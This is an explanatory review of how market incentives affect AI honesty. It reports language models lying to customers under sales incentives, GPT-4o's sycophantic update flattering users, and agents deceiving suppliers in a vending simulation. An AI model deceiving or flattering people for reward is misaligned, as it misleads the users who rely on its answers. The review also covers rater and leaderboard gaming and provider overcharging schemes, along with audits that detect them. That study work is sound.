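Only training for honesty clearly changed the rate. This is encouraging for designers, but it doesn't refute the other experiments. Reinforcement learning lasted only 50 steps and had no clear effect in the honest direction either, so it was probably too weak to teach the model much. The model also had few successes to learn from, since before training it reached the company's preferred outcome in only 10% of attempts. Nor did the reward require a lie, because the agent decided whether to issue the refund or the credit and could satisfy the company by issuing credit without giving a false reason.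 In Wei and colleagues' courtroom, by contrast, the reward depended on what the juror believed.

How often a model lied also depended greatly on its developer. Without extra training, GPT-5.5 never lied under the company's incentive and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases. With no incentive, every model with published results lied in at most about 2% of cases. A company that needs an honest agent can therefore gain a lot by choosing the right model, provided its own training doesn't undo the difference.

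### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Companies seldom describe what their training rewards, but OpenAI did so after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The version released on April 24 and 25, 2025, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and reported that some 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

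OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company combines several reward signals when training its models, including ones for correct, safe and helpful answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

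A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while the users' signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the users' signal has weight w, the flattering answer earns more when

0.7 + 0.9w > 0.9 + 0.5w, or w > 0.5

Below that weight, training favours candour, and above it, flattery. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.

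Market feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and based its decision on the users' response. By April 27, it had recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began to restore the previous version the next day.

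The case is weaker evidence about honesty than it may seem. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier chats, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes combined to cause the problem. Flattery also differs from inventing facts. But the case shows that approval from real users is no safeguard. The raters were presumably sincere, unlike the dishonest raters that developers also have to guard against, yet they preferred answers that OpenAI soon judged harmful.

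OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to stop a release even when user tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target if users eventually discover that they got bad advice, but it doesn't help with claims they never check.

### How far the experiments apply to commercial training

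All the models in these training experiments were small. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but none of these studies trained a leading commercial model. A stronger model might persuade people with true arguments and have less need for false ones. Reinforcement learning can also reward only behavior that a model tries, and GPT-5.5's results in KnownLieBench suggest that some models rarely try lying. But commercial training can involve far more attempts than an academic experiment. A model that lies once in a thousand attempts would lie a thousand times in a million, and training would reinforce the lies that made a sale.

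The simulated audiences are less of a weakness than they appear. El and Zou point out that although real people may know enough to reject a fabricated claim, sellers will increasingly have to persuade shopping agents, which are language models themselves. In the merchant experiment, such agents usually preferred listings with invented features. The simulations do leave out what happens after the sale. A customer who finds that the watch case isn't silicone can return it, and a company that subtracts returns from its measure of success will automatically penalize some false claims.

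The biggest difference between these experiments and real training is the reward. Developers such as OpenAI combine many signals, so their training is closer to Wei and colleagues' version with penalties than to the version without. A shop that fine-tunes a finished model on its own sales may use only one signal, as El and Zou did, and may not test for honesty. Companies that offer fine-tuning could require such a test. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task for safety reasons but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

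The behaviour of a finished model cannot show whether training on market success made it less honest. Newer models deceived suppliers in Vending-Bench Arena when told to maximize their balance, but outsiders don't know whether training on sales, some other training or the instructions caused this. The pricing experiments with reinforcement learning also suggest that the results of training depend on whom a model trains against. To answer the question, outsiders would need the company to disclose which signals it rewards, how much weight each has, and who or what plays the customer in training.

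The company would also have to publish a comparison. It could train two copies of the same model on the same data, one with the reward for sales or ratings and one without, and have both answer customers' questions about products whose properties are known. Independent checkers would count the false claims without knowing which copy had made them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% in the share of conversations with a false claim, they would need about 7,700 conversations with each copy, more than seven times as many as the texts El and Zou had per task. The company should report both rates as well as the relative increase, because "50% more deception" could mean five extra false claims in a thousand conversations or several extra in every conversation.

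## Can the people and companies that rate models be kept from gaming the ratings?

The users whose ratings pushed GPT-4o toward flattery were presumably sincere. But a rater who wants to change a model can give false ratings, and a company can choose which ratings of its models the public sees. Researchers have designed several ways to make honesty the best strategy for raters, but each has drawbacks or works only under strict conditions. The best-documented gaming so far is by companies that compete on a public leaderboard.

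### Averages and medians

Suppose three raters decide how formal a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. They want 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The table shows the result if the first two are honest and the third changes their report.

| Third rater's report | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, truthful | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

If the developer uses the average, the third rater gains by reporting 1.0. If the developer uses the median, the same lie changes nothing, and the only reports that change the result move it further from the 0.8 that rater wants. The median is therefore strategyproof here, but it doesn't reflect how much each rater cares. The result stays at 0.5 even if the first two care little about it and the third cares a great deal.

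In RLHF, raters choose between answers instead of reporting a number, but they can still exaggerate. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who slightly prefers answer A should choose it perhaps 55% of the time, so a rater who chooses it every time appears to have a strong preference. Raters can also vote against a rival answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites research showing that RLHF with pooled ratings works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. A rater who likes A best and sees B as its main competitor can help A by choosing a worse answer, C, over B.

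### One liar among several raters

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two recent methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof. One of them maximizes the raters' total benefit. Suppose a model can write balanced answers, which score 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, or dry ones, which score 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about warmth.

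| | Balanced | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| true value to rater 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| true value to rater 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| value rater 1 reports when pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| total after this lie | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The lie makes the developer choose dry answers, which raises rater 1's benefit from 0.50 to 0.75 and leaves rater 2 with nothing. In a similar example, the same lie also works against the other method, which maximizes the benefit of whoever is worst off. In the worst case, a single liar can make the model almost worthless to the group as a whole.

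Strategyproof methods avoid this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total benefit. The proof relies on a theorem from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, who showed that if a voting rule is strategyproof and can produce three or more outcomes, one voter must decide everything. Suppose the first of ten raters decides, and values answer A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine value B at 1 and A at 0. The rule picks A, with a total value of 1, although B has a total value of 9.99.

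The theorem allows for every possible set of preferences. The median escapes it in the first example because everyone there prefers results closer to their own ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for similar conditions in RLHF and propose a method with three steps:

1. From each rater's choices, estimate how much weight that rater gives to each feature of an answer, such as warmth, with a margin of error.
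2. For each feature, take the median weight across raters.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

The main condition is that the model can vary each feature independently of the others. The example in the table violates it, because the drier answers gain detail only by losing warmth. If the condition holds, the developer needs to know only whether each median weight is positive or negative, and a rater cannot change that to their advantage by exaggerating. Because the weights are estimates, a small incentive to lie remains. It is at most proportional to

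κ · √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and κ is smaller when those comparisons cover more of what the model might do. Quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit.

The loss in quality compared with the best model is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants. More raters (k) reduce the first term but increase the second, so a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each (n) to keep the second term unchanged.

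The first term also relies on the median coming close to the average as the number of raters grows, which may not happen if a minority feels strongly. If 70% of raters give warmth a weight of −0.1 and 30% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.23 but the median is −0.1. The method would then make the model cold, no matter how many raters there were. Kleine Buening and colleagues have not tested the method on a language model.

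### When raters cannot exaggerate

Ordinary RLHF may be closer to strategyproof than these examples suggest. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyse the standard practice of pooling all ratings without recording who gave them. They prove that the trained model has the same average effect on people as a lottery that picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer that rater chooses.

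If raters always choose the answer they prefer, even when they prefer it only slightly, each choice is a plain vote. If 60 of 100 raters prefer short answers, the model gives the short answer 60% of the time. The only way a rater can get more short answers is to vote for them, which is also the honest choice. As raters approach this consistency, RLHF approaches a strategyproof vote on each question.

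The proof applies only if each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, users ask the same kinds of questions that the raters saw, and the model reproduces the split among raters. It does not cover a model trained so strongly to maximize reward that it gives everyone short answers.

Like the median, the vote has the weakness that a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. In the worst case, a small group with a strong preference loses to a majority that hardly cares, and the lottery achieves almost none of the possible benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, including 2,387 people's preferences between model answers. Such damaging disagreements were rare in those data.

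### Charging groups for their influence

A company can use payments to encourage honest reports while still taking into account how strongly people feel. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model that describes its preferences. The company trains the model to maximize its total value to all groups, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model.

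Without payments, lying is nearly always profitable. A group that sees at least some value in every answer, but likes some more than others, gains by understating the value of the one it likes least. The payment rule, a version of the VCG mechanism from the advertising auctions, removes this gain by charging each group for the loss it causes the others:

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(θ*)

Here θ* is the model trained on all the reports, and θ₋ᵢ is the model the company would have trained without group i. W₋ᵢ is a model's total value to the other groups, minus the penalty.

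Suppose there are three possible models and no penalty. A heart clinic values them at 10, 7 and 2, and a children's hospital values them at 3, 8 and 9. The second model has the highest total, 15. If the clinic claims the second model is worth only 4 to it, the first model wins 13 to 12. Without the clinic, the company would have trained the third model, which is worth 9 to the hospital.

| Clinic's report | Model trained | Value to clinic | Payment | Net gain |
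|---|---|---|---|---|
| truthful | second | 7 | 9 − 8 = 1 | 6 |
| understates second model | first | 10 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 4 |

The lie gets the clinic a better model but costs it more than the improvement is worth. The payment rule also removes the incentive for a group to overstate its size. Sun and colleagues prove that, for common versions of the penalty, any other rule that makes honesty the best strategy can change a group's payment only by an amount that does not depend on that group's own report. Measurement errors weaken the guarantee slightly. If every reward is off by at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences.

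Calculating each group's payment under this rule requires training another model without that group, so ten groups would require ten extra training runs. The company could avoid the extra training by comparing models saved during the main run, but the rule would then no longer guarantee honesty. It could also stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the company paying a group.

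Sun and colleagues tested the rule with versions of Llama 2. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Both lies the researchers tried were profitable without payments, but honesty was best in every case when payments were added. To save computing, they chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report. The rule suits companies that buy a service together, but it would be awkward for ordinary RLHF, where the developer pays the raters.

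### Weighting raters by their record

A developer can also reward accurate raters with more influence. In Hao and Duan (2024), *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, each rater reports the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer trains the model, observes which answer customers actually prefer, and updates the rater's weight:

new weight = old weight · [1 − α · average of (r − o)²]

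where r is the reported probability, o is 1 if customers preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second, and α sets how fast weights fall. Every weight falls over time, but only the differences between them matter.

Scoring raters by squared error makes honest reporting their best strategy. Raters who believe the probability is 0.7 expect a squared error of 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.30 if they report 1. With five raters and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. If the probability really is 0.7 in every round, the honest rater ends up with about three times the expected weight of a rater who always reports 1.

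Hao and Duan prove that the accuracy gap between the weighted ratings and the best single rater shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. The gap never disappears with a plain average. The median fails too, because raters in this setting want the developer to use their own report, so they all move toward a common number regardless of what they believe. The median is strategyproof only for raters who care about the result, as in the example of formality.

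The weighting scheme has the opposite limitation. It assumes that raters want as much weight as possible over time, but someone who cares about one political topic might rate honestly for months to build up weight and then lie when that topic comes up. The scheme also treats customers' reactions as the truth, although customers may prefer flattery. Hao and Duan tested it only with randomly generated raters. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) extends the approach to workers who want payment as well as influence.

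### Scoring answers against other answers

Often the developer never learns which answer was right. Peer prediction, which economists developed in the early 2000s, scores a person's answer by how well it helps to predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely participant t is to give a certain answer, both before and after reading the answer of participant s. Participant s then earns

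log P(answer of t | answer of s) − log P(answer of t)

Suppose the expert initially gives t's answer a probability of 20%. If s's answer and reasoning raise this to 60%, s earns log 3, or about 1.1. If s's answer is misleading and lowers it to 10%, s loses about 0.7. An empty answer earns nothing. Participants also earn nothing by agreeing to give the same answer to everything, because the expert could already predict that answer.

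Honesty is a Nash equilibrium under this rule, and no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff, but the rule is not strategyproof. The basic proof assumes that everyone shares the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. If those beliefs differ, the result holds approximately when there are many participants and experts drawn from the same population.

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used peer prediction to pair better answers with worse ones from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. Training the less accurate model on 120,000 of these pairs restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in peer prediction was about 60 times smaller than the model being trained. A 7-billion-parameter judge model that rated the answers directly worked less well.

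Peer prediction also identified deceptive models better than a judge did when those models were much larger than the model evaluating them. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked against models more than 100 times larger than the evaluator. This is probably because the evaluator in peer prediction does not have to decide whether an answer is convincing. Peer prediction took 20 to 80 GPU hours for an evaluation on 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge.

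Most of the copies in the training experiment had no instructions to deceive. The proofs cover only participants who lie alone, and participants who lie according to a shared pattern could still predict each other's answers. The questions also had correct answers, so the results do not show whether the method would work for matters of taste, which make up much of what RLHF raters judge.

### How often raters actually lie

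None of these studies observed real raters lying to influence a model, so the danger that strategic raters pose to RLHF is so far a theoretical prediction. Kleine Buening and colleagues assumed such raters in their proofs, Sun and colleagues wrote the lies themselves, and Hao and Duan simulated the raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed real people's choices but treated them as honest.

A single paid rater also has little reason to lie. One person among thousands hardly affects the model, may not know how the developer combines the ratings, and could lose the job if their choices look odd. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions inattentive and ideologically motivated raters alongside strategic ones, and a developer who sees only the ratings could easily mistake one kind for another. Strategic rating is more plausible where a few large groups shape a model, as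 in Sun and colleagues' example, or where companies can gain customers from a good rating.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Companies have a reason to game the ratings on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

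In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and then chose which one to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Google had ten between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

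Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each score contains some luck, and the highest one usually belongs to a version that had good luck. If N equally good versions have a true score of s, the expected highest score is

s + σ · c(N)

where σ is the typical error in one score and c(N) grows slowly with N, from 0.56 for two versions to 2.0 for 27. With 1,000 votes in evenly matched contests, σ is about 11 points, and with 3,000 votes it is about 6. The table gives the expected inflation in points.

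| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

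Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary chance. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company exploits ordinary chance when it picks the higher score. Arena had a better case against the claim that private testing can add 100 points. That figure came from a simulation, and Arena says the researchers chose its spread of scores arbitrarily. The paper is also inconsistent. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, and in another about 50 points for 20 versions. For ten versions to gain 100 points, their scores would have to vary by about 65 points, far more than chance alone would produce. Arena estimates a gain of 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table.

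Arena also argues that private testing benefits everyone by helping companies find their best model. If the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. But it is a lead in winning votes on Arena, which a company can pursue for its own sake. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a special version "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard and released more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves.

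Companies with many models on Arena also collect more of its users' prompts, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that a language model judges the answers to that test's 500 questions, so the result doesn't show how many human votes a company could gain this way.

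### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that companies can still test dozens of versions, release the one that scores highest and keep the other scores hidden.

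Arena has not adopted either recommendation since. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions and receive the results privately. But if Arena tested a model before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. This fully removes the inflation only if the old votes no longer count. If a model gained 22 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes and Arena combines these with 2,000 new ones, about 7 of those points remain.

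Arena now requires a company that wants a score before its model is generally available to confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested, and removes the score if the two differ. This addresses the problem with Llama 4. An earlier version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026), let companies choose the standing instructions for a publicly released model during its test. The current version no longer mentions this.

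Arena has corrected other distortions that can arise without any intent to cheat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, some votes favoured the model on the left, or a model from the same company as the one the user had just been talking to. Since May 2026, Arena has estimated both effects and removed them from the scores. In June it added a leaderboard for agents that also uses people's actions, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again. Such measures can also reward the wrong behaviour. One counted how often an agent fixed a mistake after a correction from the user, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to score. In September, Arena changed it to give credit for getting things right the first time.

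Publishing the private scores would take Arena little extra work, since it already calculates them for the companies. If readers knew that a model was the best of 27 versions, each with about 1,000 votes, they could allow for luck having added up to 22 points to its score before comparing it with a model tested once.

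## Does payment by the token reward providers for overcharging?

Customers usually pay a language model's provider a fixed price per token. A customer can read each answer but cannot see how the model split the text into tokens. Many models also reason at length before they answer, and the provider may charge for this reasoning while showing only a summary of it. The customer also cannot see which model produced the answer. Economists use the term moral hazard for situations like this, where one side can profit from actions that the other side pays for but cannot observe.

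### One text, several token counts

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks where a conference will take place. The model answers "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens: "Tang", "ier", the comma and "Morocco". The provider could claim that the model wrote "Morocco" as "Mor", "oc" and "co", which would bring the total to six tokens, and the customer would pay 50% more for the same answer. (The paper's text gives the total as seven, but the split it prints has six.)

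Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, analyse this as a principal-agent problem, with the customer as principal and the provider as agent. The provider's profit from an answer is

r · (tokens reported) − c · (tokens generated) − cost of finding a false split

where r is the price of a token and c is the cost of producing one. Once the model has written the answer, the second term is fixed, so every extra token in the report adds r to the profit.

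A customer can count the tokens with the model's public tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. But models sometimes produce unusual splits, so a mismatch in one answer is weak evidence of overcharging. Velasco and colleagues therefore ask what would happen if providers had to reveal the probability of every token. Many providers use top-p sampling, which limits the model to the smallest set of most likely next tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.95 and "Morocco" has a probability of 0.97 after "Tangier," the model can only choose "Morocco," so a customer could tell that a provider reporting "Mor" had misreported the tokens.

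To overcharge as much as possible without being exposed, a provider would have to find the longest split in which every token passes this test. Velasco and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the text. They show that a fast method could also find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once, which is a well-known hard problem.

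But a provider can cheat without using the longest split. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens further and reports the result only if it passes the test. With the small model Llama-3.2-1B, the overcharge reached 11.2% when p was 0.99, 1.8% when p was 0.95 and 0.28% when p was 0.90. The extra revenue could far exceed the cost of running the test. These figures come from a setting that makes the model's choice of words unusually random, which developers sometimes use for creative writing. They also assume that the provider reveals the probabilities. A provider that keeps them secret can split tokens much more freely.

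### Charging by the character

The customer can count the characters in an answer, and that count stays the same even if the provider misreports how the text was split into tokens. At four characters per token, a price of $10 per million tokens equals $2.50 per million characters. "Tangier, Morocco" has 16 characters, including the comma and the space. The table shows what a customer would pay for a million such answers.

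| Reported split | Tokens per answer | Paying by the token | Paying by the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| true split | 4 | $40 | $40 |
| "Morocco" in three pieces | 6 | $60 | $40 |
| every character separate | 16 | $160 | $40 |

Velasco and colleagues prove that, among rules that add up a price for each token, only those based on characters remove a provider's motive to misreport how a text was split into tokens. A provider can always report a text one character at a time. If a token cost less than its characters do separately, the provider would earn more by splitting it, and if it cost more, the provider would earn more by merging the characters. The price of a token must therefore equal the sum of the prices of its characters.

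When providers charge by the character, their revenue no longer follows their computing costs. Suppose a million tokens cost the provider $8 to produce. At four characters per token, the text brings in $10, but in a language with two characters per token it brings in $5, and the provider loses $3. In a test with prompts in many languages and an original profit margin of 20%, about 92% of Llama-3.2-1B's answers stayed profitable. The losses came from answers with few characters per token, such as replies to prompts in languages other than English. This pricing rule allows a higher price for, say, Thai characters, but that would not help with languages that share the English alphabet.

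Charging by the character would still reward a provider for making its model wordy, because a longer answer has more characters as well as more tokens. Customers also cannot count the characters in reasoning they never see. A service funded by advertising or a fixed monthly fee has no such reason to lengthen answers, but it still saves money by using a cheaper model. OpenAI does this with Dots and has not hidden it.

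### An audit of token counts

Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez designed an audit for false splits. The auditor sends the provider one prompt after another and does the following for each answer:

1. Estimate how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly this text.
2. Subtract the estimate from the reported number of tokens to get the excess, E.
3. Update a running score M, which starts at 1:

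new M = old M · (1 + λE)

4. Accuse the provider if M rises above 20.

λ is a small number that sets how strongly each answer counts. If the provider is honest, E is zero on average, so M has no tendency to grow. A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check after every answer and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

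With Llama-3.2-1B, λ was 0.07. A provider that always added two tokens would multiply M by about 1.14 per answer and pass 20 after 23 answers. One that always added a single token would take 45. Real answers vary more than this, but Velasco and colleagues caught the dishonest providers they simulated within about 70 answers. They also audited each simulated honest provider 150 times, with up to 100 answers per audit, and never accused one.

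The audit needs few queries, but the auditor must have access to the model's next-token probabilities and run the model about seven times per answer to make the estimate. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this for a model with public weights. For a secret model, the developer would have to give an auditor access, perhaps because a regulator required it. The auditor could also use old bills that customers had saved, so a provider could not avoid being caught by becoming honest when the audit began. All the cheating in these experiments was simulated. They show that reporting false splits would be profitable and that an auditor could catch it, but not that any company has done it.

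### An audit for padding

A provider that runs the advertised model and counts its tokens correctly can still inflate the bill by secretly making the model write more. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways to do this on four open models. Every method made answers to multiple-choice questions at least ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. A judge model rated 97% of answers as natural with the two least conspicuous methods, but only 25% with the most aggressive one.

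The researchers found that padding has diminishing returns. The first intervention makes the model much less likely to stop, and further ones add little. Their audit uses this effect by asking 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request for step-by-step reasoning. An honest service's answers should be much longer the second time, while answers that are already padded should lengthen less.

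Each question scores 2 if the second answer is no longer than the first, 1 if it is longer by up to about 60%, and 0 otherwise. The audit flags a service if its three highest scores add up to 3 or more. Using only the highest scores helps catch providers that pad some requests but not others.

The audit takes 40 calls and no other access to the model, so an ordinary customer can do it. The reported detection score of 85.1% is the alarm rate averaged over all levels of cheating, from padding no requests to padding every one, so it is not the chance of catching a given cheat. With 50 questions, the score rises to 94.4%. The false alarm rate averaged under 2% for each of three kinds of standing instructions, but reached 7.3% for one model told to be a helpful assistant. The audit assumes that customers can see all the text they pay for, so it does not cover hidden reasoning.

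Chen and colleagues then audited 15 live services that sell access to OpenAI's models, and flagged seven. They stress that this does not prove cheating, and the pattern of results gives another reason for doubt. All seven sold models from the GPT-5 series, while none of the four services selling the older GPT-4o-mini was flagged. Six of the seven scored exactly 3, the lowest score that leads to a flag. The researchers had set their thresholds using other companies' models, and GPT-5 models may respond less to a request for reasoning steps. Auditing the same models through OpenAI's own service would help to show whether the flags reflect cheating or the models' normal behavior.

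### A cheaper model under the same name

A provider that substitutes a cheaper model saves money on every answer, however it bills the customer. The substitution is also hard to detect from text alone. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a dishonest provider could recognize test questions and answer those with the right model, or mix the two models at random. If it swaps 5% of answers, an audit of 20 questions has a 36% chance of containing no swapped answer. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes occasional substitution as the hard and economically important case, because it saves money while leaving most responses unchanged.

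Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which can look like a swap. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that flagged a different model in 78% of tests and a slight change in randomness in only 8%, but a change in how much the model reasons in 61%. Some customers would count a change in reasoning as a downgrade too. For services that hide the full reasoning, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes identifying the model from its reasoning summaries.

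The strongest evidence from real services is of substitution by intermediaries. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, companies that sell access to many developers' models through one account. They trained a program to recognize each model by its answers. When they used GPT-5 through its official service, the program attributed 97% of the answers to GPT-5. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5. The figure was above 90% at four of them, but 48%, 35% and 13% at three others.

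The researchers also checked the bills for GPT-4o against each gateway's own prices and reported token counts. The official service and eight gateways billed correctly, while the other two gateways charged 7.6% and 62.8% too much. The causes are unknown. Overbilling and signs of model substitution did not go together. The gateway with the fewest recognizable GPT-5 answers billed correctly, and the one that overbilled by 62.8% mostly seemed to supply the right models. A bill that passes this check can still hide a problem. One gateway charged its published price for every token it reported, but it reported about 365,000 output tokens for a set of questions on which the official service used 201,000. Lin and colleagues' data cannot show whether its answers were longer, its count was false or another model wrote the answers.

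Unofficial resellers look worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three resellers. Of these 24 offers, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their answers to chosen questions. The test wrongly rejected 3% of honest services in a controlled trial, so chance cannot explain 11 failures. At one reseller, the model sold as GPT-4o-mini answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

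In four of the 11 failures, however, the answers matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered. A reseller trying to cheat would have little reason to supply one, so careless routing or errors in the test seem more likely. Even though Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test at all three resellers, its accuracy there on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% on Google's own service.

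### Paying for measured quality

A customer who cannot see which model ran can still judge what it produced. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, propose to make payment depend on a quality score. Suppose a good model costs the provider 5 cents per programming task and passes the tests 60% of the time, while a cheap one costs 1 cent and passes 40% of the time. At a fixed price of 6 cents per task, the provider earns 1 cent with the good model and 5 cents with the cheap one. If the customer instead pays t cents for a pass and nothing for a failure, the good model is at least as profitable when

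0.6t − 5 ≥ 0.4t − 1, or t ≥ 20

The customer then pays 12 cents per task on average, twice the fixed price. If the cheap model passed 50% of the time, t would have to be 40 and the average payment would be 24 cents. The contract is therefore most expensive when the models are hard to tell apart, which is also when a swap does the least damage on average. Saig and colleagues found this pattern with three sizes of Code Llama. The contract was more expensive for an easy set of programming problems than for a harder one, because the models' pass rates were closer together on the easy set.

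Customers rarely know a provider's costs, so they have to pay enough to cover the largest plausible cost difference between the models. This added between 1.7% and 15%, depending on whether the customer wanted to limit the highest payment, the average payment or the variation in payments. For conversations that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10, contracts designed to limit the highest payment or the variation paid nothing for the lowest score, a bonus for the highest and a fixed amount for every score between.

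Such a contract also removes the gain from false splits, and from padding unless the judge rewards length. But a customer who scores the output can save money by marking good work down, and a provider can tune its model to please a known judge. All these tests used models from the Llama 2 generation and standard benchmark questions, so the prices are weak evidence about current services.

Later work deals with the cost and timing of the scoring. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the customer checks a cheap signal, such as the length of the answer, before deciding whether to pay for a proper evaluation. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) covers subscriptions and pay-as-you-go services, which have no fixed end. It ties pay to evidence that accumulates with use, like the running score in the audit of token counts.

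### Reputation and competition

A large developer has strong reasons not to cheat. False token counts would breach its contracts, and a single proven case could cost it more in lost business than it had gained. Velasco and colleagues reply that well-known companies have cheated before when customers couldn't check, as when carmakers falsified emissions data. They also point to the growing number of small providers with less reputation to lose. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found, 15 were run by people who did not clearly identify themselves, and four of the 17 have since closed. Ratings like those in online shops would do little to restrain a reseller that can reopen under another name.

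Competition can make the problem worse if customers compare prices per token. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens. A dishonest one could advertise the same model for $8 and report 25% more tokens than the model generated. It would earn as much per answer as its honest rival and win the customers who look only at the advertised price.

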